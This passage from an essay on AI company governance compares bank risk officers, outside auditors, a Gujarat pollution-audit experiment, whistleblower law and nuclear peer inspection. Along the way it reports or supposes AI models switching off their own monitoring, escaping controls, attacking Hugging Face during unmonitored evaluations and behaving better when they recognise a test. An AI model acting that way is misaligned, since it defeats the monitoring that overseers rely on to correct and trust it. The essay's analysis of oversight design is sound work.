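They combined the six measures into one index, with weights based on how the measures vary together. The pay measure is rough because companies disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, so in about four-fifths of cases the researchers had to estimate it from what other executives earned.

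Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. Ellul and Yerramilli urge great caution about the size of these effects, which come from a simple comparison between companies in two unusual years.

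Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score was associated with 5% to 13% less tail risk, depending on the method. The average company's shares fell by 4.7% on its worst days, so a stronger risk office would have reduced that to between 4.1% and 4.4%. This modest benefit wouldn't by itself save a bank that had made a ruinous bet.

Shareholders seem to have noticed the benefit only once the crisis came. Companies with higher scores had better share returns in 2007 and 2008 but not in other years. A chief executive who strengthened risk management in 2004 could therefore expect little reward from investors until 2007. An AI company may face the same problem.

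### Did careful banks choose strong risk officers?

To some extent they probably did. Ellul and Yerramilli found stronger risk management at companies with more independent directors, and weaker risk management where the chief executive had been in charge longer. *Bank CEO Materialism, Corporate Culture and Risk* reports that banks with "materialistic" chief executives had lower scores on the same index and more tail risk than banks with frugal ones. The limited evidence reviewed in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015) also suggests a bank's wider governance determines how strong its risk management is.

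Banks also seem slow to learn. Those that suffered most in Russia's 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk management than other banks over the following decade, and did not strengthen it any faster. If banks matched their controls to the dangers they faced, these banks should have improved the most. Ellul and Yerramilli take the findings as a sign that a fairly fixed culture shapes both how much risk a bank takes and how well it controls that risk.

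To try to separate the effect of the risk office from that of the culture, they first compared each company with itself over time, which removes the influence of any culture that doesn't change. Tail risk was still lower after years in which a company scored higher, and this comparison gave the larger estimate of 13%. However, a bank that became more cautious might have both strengthened its risk office and sold its riskiest assets.

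They therefore looked for something that would raise a company's score without reflecting its own caution. Almost all the companies improved their risk management between 1998 and 2000, so the researchers used the average improvement among other companies of similar size to predict each company's later score. Companies with higher predicted scores also had less tail risk. This test works only if the improvements at similar companies had no other connection with a company's later risk, which is hard to be sure of because banks of similar size often have similar businesses and similar hopes of a government rescue. A third test, which allowed for a possible effect of past risk on the score, gave the same result.

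Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't entirely explain their findings. That careful claim seems about right. The risk offices probably did some good, but nobody can say how much of the difference they caused.

The index is also a weaker measure of independence than its components suggest. It measures how senior the risk officer is and how experienced and active the directors are, but not whether the risk officer can block a trade or who can dismiss them. Every bank in the study appointed and paid its own risk officer. When the researchers split the index into its two parts, lower tail risk in the crisis was associated mainly with the quality of the board's committee, and higher profits with the risk officer's relative pay. Neither part had a clear effect on tail risk when the researchers compared each company with itself over the longer period.

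Mortgage lending provides some supporting evidence. Before the crisis, many lenders sold their loans to investors, so they had less reason to care whether borrowers could repay. *Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) studied such loans and found, in Ellul and Yerramilli's summary, that fewer borrowers defaulted when the lender's risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' pay. A lender that pays its risk manager well may also be careful in other ways.

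Keys and colleagues also found that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans. Regulation therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone checks a company's decisions well, but regulators can sometimes prompt useful changes. *Risk governance*, a later study, looked at American banks that adopted stricter standards after regulators intervened. It found better financial performance at those whose boards adopted "risk appetite" practices, which set how much risk a bank will accept. Because regulators started the change, the banks' own caution is a less likely explanation for the better performance, though more careful banks may still have complied more fully.

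### Silicon Valley Bank's missing risk officer

By 2008, every company in the study had a chief risk officer, but a bank can still leave the post empty. Silicon Valley Bank had nobody working as chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022. Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April and left in October, and her successor didn't start until December, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

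Interest rates rose quickly during those months and reduced the value of the long-term bonds the bank had bought with customers' deposits. In March 2023 customers rushed to withdraw their money and the bank failed. At the time, it was the biggest American bank failure in more than a decade.

The vacancy was badly timed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the bank had bought most of those bonds while it still had a risk officer. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage its risks. A board that understood the danger would probably have filled the post sooner, so the vacancy may have been a symptom of the problem as well as a cause. The board seat that Anthropic's trust left empty in 2026 has a different purpose, but nobody could use its powers either while it was empty.

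The Federal Reserve also criticised its own supervisors for not fully appreciating how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and for doing too little about the weaknesses they found. Michael Barr, who led the review, said that they "failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*). The supervisors acted too late even though the bank couldn't dismiss them, which is one of the main protections that gatekeepers inside companies lack. Protecting a gatekeeper from the company removes one reason for weakness, but the gatekeeper can still be slow, badly informed or reluctant to cause trouble.

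The Federal Reserve's own staff wrote that review of its work. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* now describes it as expedited and limited in scope, and announces a new review by an outside firm, Starling. News of the appointment came three years after Silicon Valley Bank failed, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted* (2026).

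### When the client pays the auditor

A company normally chooses and pays its outside auditor, and can replace one that causes trouble. The auditor therefore depends on the company, even though it may seem more independent than a risk officer because it has other clients and its own staff.

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took Bass off the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after admitting it had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, lost almost all of its business the following year.

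Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It put the auditors of listed companies under a new nonprofit body that decides who may do audits, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also made a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. The act and rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2003 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients.

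Under these rules, Andersen could not have earned so much from consulting for Enron, and Enron's managers could not have chosen the auditor on their own. But companies still pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the SEC wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, and Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

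Evidence also comes from credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. At one agency, an internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Another study compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

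### An experiment with 473 factories

Duflo and colleagues then tested their own reform with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had needed to hire and pay a firm to audit them every year. An audit firm could inspect the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all of the measurements.

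The experiment covered 473 plants around the state's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report concluded.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
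4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also had the colleges check a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported under each system with what the colleges measured.

| | Old system | New system |
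|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that were just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings of airborne particles that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

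Chance decided which plants got the new system, so careful plants could not choose it. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the share of readings they reported as legal was 18 percentage points lower under the new one, so the new system did more than attract more honest auditors. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution honestly, and did so more often when honesty no longer risked losing them a client.

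The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own research network, J-PAL, puts the fall at 28%. This result is less certain than the effect on reporting. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the estimate shrinks by a third to almost a half if extreme readings from a few very dirty plants are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

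The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants were the ones that cleaned up. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in fewer than 10% of cases when they were slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when they exceeded it tenfold, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report. More accurate audits would probably have changed little if nobody had acted on them.

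The researchers can't say how much each part of the reform contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not test it separately. The parts also seem to depend on one another. If auditors received a high fixed fee without checks, they could keep the money and skip the work. Even with checks, auditors could still win customers by being known as lenient unless they were assigned at random. A two-year trial also can't rule out that the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors.

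Gujarat's regulator approved the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the research. Software now assigns the auditors, so officials can't steer a plant towards a friendly one either. J-PAL says plants pay a fixed cost for their audits. The company being checked can therefore pay for the audit, provided it can't choose the auditor or withhold payment after a bad report.

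### What would work for AI

AI companies could copy much of this design. They could pay fixed fees into a common fund, and an outside body could assign evaluators at random from an approved list. That body could use the fund to pay the evaluators and a second team that repeats some of the tests.

The parts work better together. Suppose an evaluator could win $1 million of repeat business by falsely reporting that a model is safe, and a second team repeats 20% of evaluations and always detects a false report. Lying is then profitable unless getting caught would cost the evaluator more than $5 million. If the company can't choose its evaluator, the evaluator can't win that business by lying, so a much smaller penalty is enough to deter it.

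This calculation assumes that the second team can recognise a false report. In Gujarat that was fairly easy, because the limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre and the auditors and colleges used the same equipment at the same places in the plant. AI evaluators have no agreed unit for the risk of losing control of a model. Two honest teams can also get different results because one is better at drawing out a model's abilities. If the second team could expose only half of the false reports, the penalty in the example would have to rise from $5 million to $10 million. It would also sometimes fall on an evaluator who had made an honest mistake.

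A risk can be hard to measure even when it is defined numerically. METR saw Anthropic's private figures and still couldn't be sure whether the July models had crossed the company's threshold for AI-accelerated research, and choosing the evaluator at random wouldn't have settled that question.

Paying AI evaluators a bonus for accuracy would be especially risky. The researchers in Gujarat could compare each auditor's reading with a second measurement of the same chimney or drain. Without a reliable measurement, the bonus would reward AI evaluators for agreeing with a second team. Evaluators who noticed a danger that others had missed would lose money, so they would have a reason to report what they expected others to find.

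Plants in both groups also knew when the auditors were coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day. Unannounced visits help with that problem in a factory, but they help less with an AI model that can recognise a test from its contents and behave better than it would in normal use.

Some important facts about AI companies are much easier to check than how dangerous a model is. An auditor could establish whether a company's monitors were running during a particular evaluation. OpenAI's were not running before the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor could also count how often models had escaped their controls, using a definition fixed in advance. California and OpenAI might then have agreed on whether the number was 80 or 27. A fund with randomly assigned auditors could start with checks like these and leave the harder judgements about a model's dangers until the tests improve.

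The small number of companies and evaluators would be another difficulty. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the sample, but far fewer organisations can test a frontier AI model. A new evaluator also needs time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time when getting to know a client is expensive. That would suit AI evaluators too, although a longer assignment gives the company more time to win its evaluator over, perhaps with the promise of a job.

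## Oversight inside the company

An outside evaluator needs time to learn how an AI company's systems work, but the company's own staff already know. A company could therefore get an informed check on its releases by giving some employees or directors enough independence to refuse to approve a release. Older industries have developed several ways of doing this, but AI companies have adopted few of them.

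### A launch planned for Thursday

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Thursday. On Tuesday a tester finds that the model switched off its own monitoring in 3 of 200 trials. The head of product thinks the test is faulty, the tester wants three months to investigate, and the chief executive agrees with the head of product.

A board safety committee with a veto could stop a launch if it heard about the product's trials in time. If it had its own staff, they could read the trial logs one day and repeat the test the next. Without staff, the directors would probably get a summary from the head of product and approve the launch. OpenAI's committee has a veto but no publicly known staff of its own.

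The default outcome when the committee doesn't decide also matters. If a director's absence keeps the committee from acting, the model is delayed if every launch needs the committee's written approval, but released if the committee has to vote to stop a launch.

A chief risk officer works at the company full time and would probably hear about the trials the same day. An officer who reports to the chief executive would be overruled by Tuesday evening. One who reports to the board can phone its chair without asking permission, and only the board can cut that officer's pay or dismiss them. But most risk officers advise rather than decide, so the most likely result is that the officer objects strongly in writing and the company still launches on Thursday. Evidence from American banks suggests that senior risk officers do some good, but it doesn't show how much.

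Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work and report to its board. They would have no say on Thursday, but an audit in the spring could have shown whether the monitoring logs were reliable, which is what the tester and the head of product are arguing about.

Banks often combine these roles in an arrangement called the three lines. Operating teams, here the builders, must control the risks they create. A separate risk function sets limits and challenges them, and internal audit checks both. In the example, the risk function might have ruled months ago that no model may launch if it disables its monitoring in more than 1 in 1,000 trials. The tester would then only have to point to the rule. The chief executive might still override it, but would have to sign an exception that the auditors would see.

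Three layers of oversight can give false comfort if they all rely on the same evidence. Suppose the operating teams, the risk function and the auditors each miss 30% of serious weaknesses. If they work independently, only 2.7% of weaknesses get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if they all rely on the builders' test results, and those results fail to show a weakness 20% of the time, about 22% get past.

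Pay affects how strongly employees object to a launch. A risk officer with no launch bonus may still own $4 million of company shares, and if an objection leads to a three-month delay that lowers the share price by 5%, the officer loses $200,000. The company could pay risk officers entirely in cash, much as Anthropic bars its trustees from holding its stock. But it would need a lot of cash to match what its product developers earn, and a risk officer who hopes for promotion would still have a reason to please the head of product.

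Finally, the tester could use a protected channel for dissent, such as an anonymous message to a director. The board might then learn about the three trials even after everyone else had decided not to mention them. But if only four people have seen the logs, the head of product can guess who wrote the message, and the tester may not send it if they foresee this.

The table assumes that a company sets up each design well.

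| Design | Information | Power to stop | Own staff and money | Protection from removal by those checked | Duty to answer to someone else | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee with veto and staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only if a nonprofit or regulator oversees it | Approves what managers show it |
| Chief risk officer | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Objects and is overruled |
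| Internal audit | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | Checks procedures rather than dangers |
| Three lines | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Everyone relies on the same tests |
| Pay not tied to releases | No | No | No | Partly: a delay costs them no pay | No | Promotion still rewards speed |
| Protected dissent | Partly | No | No | Partly | Only if it leads to a regulator | Staff don't trust it, or use it too late |

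Of the six designs, only the board committee could reliably stop the launch, but it depends on others to tell it that something is wrong. All six are weak on accountability to someone else, because a company's board normally answers to shareholders, who profit from the release.

### What an internal auditor would do all year

Internal audit is standard at listed companies and banks, but most AI companies' safety frameworks don't mention it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels at which auditors could work.

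At the model level, auditors would check whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how the model really behaves. These checks address the danger directly, but they require scarce experts, delay releases and go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. At the system level, auditors would check access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary IT and security auditors have most of the skills for this. At the governance level, auditors would check who may approve a release, who may override an objection and whether warnings reach the right people. These checks cost the least and stay valid longest, because companies don't often change these rules.

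Major models come out about every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues. An annual audit that examined only the current model would therefore miss about two in three. An annual audit would still be frequent enough for governance, so a company could audit its decision rules once a year and its tests much more often.

A system-level audit in early 2026 might have helped OpenAI most. Its monitors did not run on the evaluations from which its models attacked Hugging Face, and an auditor could have noticed this by comparing the list of evaluations with the list of monitored ones. But the audit plan would have had to cover models still being tested. Gomez and colleagues point out that outside checks largely miss the risks of using models internally before release.

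Auditors need access to sensitive material, and each person with access could leak it. An entirely in-house team reduces this risk but is less independent. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive employed by the company brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access. They also cite an earlier warning by the researcher Jonas Schuett that auditors would find it hard to stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies. At OpenAI or Anthropic, it would be better for the audit chief to report to a committee of independent directors than to the whole board, which includes the chief executive.

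European rules may push companies in this direction. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages its most serious risks adequately, but they don't have to create an audit department.

### How common are these designs?

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework didn't mention the practice, to 100%, and gave firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores.

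The median score for governance was 20%. These are the results for the internal designs:

| Practice | Highest scores | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%; nine at 10% or less |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Three at 25%; eight at 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Two at 25%; two at 10%; seven at 0% |
| Someone whose job is to challenge managers | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | Two at 25%; seven at 10% or less |
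| Central risk function | NVIDIA, 50% | Naver 25%; Magic 10%; nine at 0% |
| Policy on speaking up | Anthropic and G42, 90% | Microsoft and xAI 75%; most others 10% or less |

A company that copied the best provision on each governance criterion would score 75%, but doing the same for risk analysis and evaluation would give only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the industry may not yet know how to measure some of AI's dangers, whereas good models of governance exist and companies haven't adopted them. This seems right, because companies can make governance changes such as hiring an auditor without new scientific research.

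The scores measure published policy rather than practice. OpenAI scores 90% for a board committee that has no known staff. xAI scores 75% for its policy on speaking up, but it released Grok 4 without the model card its framework had led people to expect. Google DeepMind scores 12% on governance, partly because it replaced the names of three safety councils in its framework with the phrase "appropriate governance function", though the councils may still meet as often as before.

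The study's 2026 revision also scores Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the version that dropped the promise to pause. The researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write the framework of one of the companies they scored. That company is G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came second on governance with 38%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score so that others can check them.

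Anthropic received a high score for having a risk officer, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer is supposed to make decisions or challenge them. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and deployment decisions and also makes sure that the scaling policy has enough resources. If a launch were disputed, an officer who had already approved the plan would have to admit a mistake in order to object.

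### Three people who left

When formal checks fail, staff can still object in public, usually by resigning. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, did so in May 2024. The team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and according to Lawfare, OpenAI had publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, mostly on old hardware.

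Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) describes how OpenAI dissolved the team when its leaders left and gave public reassurances about safety. Fortune (2024) named eight more safety researchers who had left by August. Leike's warning drew a lot of attention, but there is little sign that it got the remaining staff more computing power.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic prompted the public warnings of September 2026, had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Coxon objected that the companies' safety work can't withstand the pressure on it, and that private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to develop such systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs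 are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon did not call the safety work fake.

Anthropic officially replied that it has some of the industry's strongest safeguards. But Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, said that Coxon was right and that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) argues that these endorsements, rather than the message, explain why Coxon's first post reached 169 million views when Leike's had reached 6 million.

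The agreement was only partial. Coxon thought the solution might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, whereas Amodei's plan for slowing down did not involve halting training. According to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to work on alignment. He published the plan in an essay four days after Coxon resigned. But paddo notes that the essay's launch involved four chief executives, so Amodei had probably planned at least part of it before Coxon left.

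David Robinson, who wrote OpenAI's launch safety reports, had a job closer to a gatekeeper's. When he left in October, he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but he thought they couldn't be careful enough while the company rushed from launch to launch. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, which use layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

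*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's answer that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. The company also said it was making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that same week, which supports that claim. But most of its answer lists new safeguards, and Robinson had complained that people were too rushed to use safeguards well.

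If Robinson is right, a company could adopt every design in the table and they could still fail. A committee can demand a complete safety report, but it will struggle to notice that the people who wrote the report had no time to think about it.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Five days after Robinson's essay appeared, Bengio published his open letter urging people who prioritise safety to leave frontier companies. He addressed it to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", and he begins by describing his own years of motivated reasoning about AI's risks.

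Employees who leave can speak more freely and take their expertise to organisations that have little of it. Joe Benton publicly called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" while still at Anthropic, and has since joined METR. Resignations can also make a company's private opinions public, as Coxon's did.

But if only cautious people leave, the company becomes less cautious. On a safety team of 20, for example, eight people might be willing to openly oppose a dangerous release. If six of them resign and the company replaces them with people who wouldn't object, the share of objectors falls from 40% to 10%. Those who leave also lose access to the logs. In the launch example, a tester who had resigned in August would never have seen the three trials.

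Bengio's advice therefore seems stronger for builders than for gatekeepers. A leading builder's resignation reduces the company's ability to make more powerful models, at least until it finds a replacement, while a gatekeeper's resignation weakens a check on the company. The advice would also apply to gatekeepers whom nobody listens to, since they lend the company credibility without making it safer. Leike may have been in that position.

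Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic and still says publicly that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. This suggests that senior staff there can be frank without resigning. It may be harder for junior staff. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left the company in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most".

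Employees who stay despite their concerns risk always finding another reason to stay a little longer. As a partial remedy, they can write down in advance what would make them resign, such as a launch over the safety team's written objection, and show it to a friend outside the company. They could then tell more easily whether they were changing their minds for good reasons. A group of employees who did this together would have more influence, because a company can quickly replace one tester but probably not 30.

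### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has barred companies from punishing some employees for reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power over the problem. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe either that the company has broken the law's rules for frontier AI or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

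Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously, give them monthly updates on any investigation, and normally pass the reports to directors every quarter. This schedule may suit a slow problem such as an underfunded team, but it would be too slow for a launch two days away unless somebody chose to move faster.

The law leaves out a lot:

- It doesn't cover most builders. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably wouldn't have qualified. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees, but only when they report suspected lawbreaking.
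- It doesn't protect people who go to the press or post on social media, which is how all three of the researchers above got attention.
- It doesn't cover a general complaint that a company is moving too fast. None of the three clearly described a violation or a specific danger of the kind that the law requires.

A model that switches off its monitoring in 3 of 200 trials may be dangerous, but the tester in the example would have to guess whether a court would consider that danger specific and substantial.

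Other laws fill some of the gaps. US federal law protects employees of listed companies who report that investors have been misled. This might cover an employee who thought a listed AI company had misdescribed its safety thresholds in a securities filing. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can also protect people who go public, for instance if they reported a problem to the authorities and nobody acted. But most frontier AI researchers work in America, which seems to have no federal law written for AI whistleblowers.

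In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous channel to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about that officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, in ways that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. According to Stelling and colleagues, no other company in their study made a similar promise about these agreements. OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblower policy but does not commit the company to protecting people who use it.

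Even a good policy leaves a company free to punish leaks. Bot Mutiny notes, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Outsiders don't know what the researchers shared or with whom, so they can't tell whether the company was protecting its secrets or silencing criticism. Other employees can't tell either, and some will decide it is safer to say nothing.

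### A company can close any office it opened

The main objection to oversight inside a company is that the people being checked control the budget. OpenAI's Superalignment team is the clearest example. The team had a public mandate, famous leaders and a promise of resources, but OpenAI disbanded it within a year. Managers could undermine the team without overruling it, by giving it less computing power than they had promised and waiting for its leaders to give up. The same could happen to a risk officer, an audit team or a committee's staff.

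This objection is strong, but relying only on outsiders can mean losing the chance to act early. Staff at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages in May 2026, and the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face in mid-July. For about two months, only people inside the company could have acted on the warning signs. Outside evaluators can now work inside OpenAI, but they still depend on the company to let them in and show them the right logs.

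A company can make its internal checks harder to remove by agreeing to notify an outside body within days whenever it cuts a safety team's budget, removes a gatekeeper or overrides a written objection. That body wouldn't need to understand the model to ask why. If OpenAI had made such an agreement in 2023, it would have had to explain why its Superalignment team was getting a tenth or less of the promised computing power while Leike was still at the company and could dispute the explanation.

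## An industry that polices itself: nuclear power as a model

An AI company could also agree to be checked by its competitors. American nuclear power companies have inspected and graded one another's plants since shortly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and a federal regulator inspects the plants separately. Some people now propose a similar arrangement for AI.

### Why one accident threatened every plant

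On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A valve had stuck open in a similar reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and operators there had made the same mistake. They noticed in time, but nobody made sure that other plants learned from it.

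The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) wanted strict federal rules but warned that obeying them would not guarantee safety. It said the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence", evaluate plants independently and share what it learned from faults. The commission suggested that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which power companies had just created, do this work.

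Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes the surprising success of this self-regulation. The companies policed themselves because an accident at any plant could ruin them all, hence the book's title. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany decided to close all 17 of its reactors, which the think tank CNAS (2025) cites as a warning to the AI industry.

The federal Price-Anderson Act also ties American plants together financially. If an accident does more damage than a plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. The blogger Jack Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and says power companies understood this only after Three Mile Island.

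### How operators inspect one another

INPO describes its own methods in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May 2026. INPO has about 375 staff, some on loan from power companies, and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. Its teams visit each plant roughly every two years. They watch operators deal with simulated emergencies, compare the plant with the industry's best, score it from 1 to 5 and report the results to the company's chief executive.

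The public doesn't see the scores, because INPO thinks staff would be less frank if outsiders could use its reports. Other chief executives do hear about them, at a meeting they must attend, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of a large power company, said he always knew how its two Michigan reactors were doing but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units.

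A bad score also costs money, because INPO's reports go to an insurer that the power companies own together, and the results affect premiums. If a company ignores INPO, INPO can appeal to the company's directors and, as a last resort, suspend its membership. INPO can't close a plant, but it must make sure the NRC hears about any breach of federal rules it finds.

INPO therefore has good information and its own staff, but no power to stop anything. The people it checks also oversee it, since its board consists of its own chief executive and its members' chief executives.

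Members must report the most urgent faults to INPO within six of its working days and less urgent ones within about a month. OpenAI noticed the messages between its agents in May 2026. Under a similar rule, even a report made at the later deadline would have reached other companies before the attack on Hugging Face in July, and someone there might have recognised the danger.

*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The median American plant now produces more than 93% of its possible output, and unplanned shutdowns are much rarer than they used to be. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979 and operators gained experience, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

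Safety is also unusually profitable in nuclear power. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a company that prevents faults usually earns more. A dangerous flaw in an AI model, by contrast, might not interrupt sales.

### Three years of warnings at Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining and told the company's chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a 5, the worst score at the time, and in late 1986 they improved its score to a 4.

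On 31 March 1987 the NRC, acting on a tip, ordered the plant to close because operators were falling asleep at the controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reports that they had been doing so for at least five months, so INPO improved the plant's score at about the time this was happening. The tip came from General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional, and who had first complained to the company's managers without success.

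INPO's president, Zack Pate, described what happened next in a letter to the company's directors in January 1988. Senior managers kept treating the trouble as a problem with the plant rather than with head office. One told Pate that an outside consulting firm agreed, but the firm's president told him the opposite the next day. INPO also had to press for access to the company's internal investigation, which revealed worse misconduct than managers had reported. Pate pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while apparently nobody at head office had been held accountable. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

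Austin, the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin, 1988). Four days later the company announced Austin's early retirement. The NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Status Report* describes this as a response to INPO's letter (Linville, 1988). In March the chief executive announced that he would retire too, although he would stay on the board (Philadelphia Electric Company, 1988).

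INPO's pressure clearly helped remove the president, but it took three years, and by then the plant had been shut for ten months. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. INPO had been making similar criticisms since 1984, but they had much more force once the NRC closed the plant.

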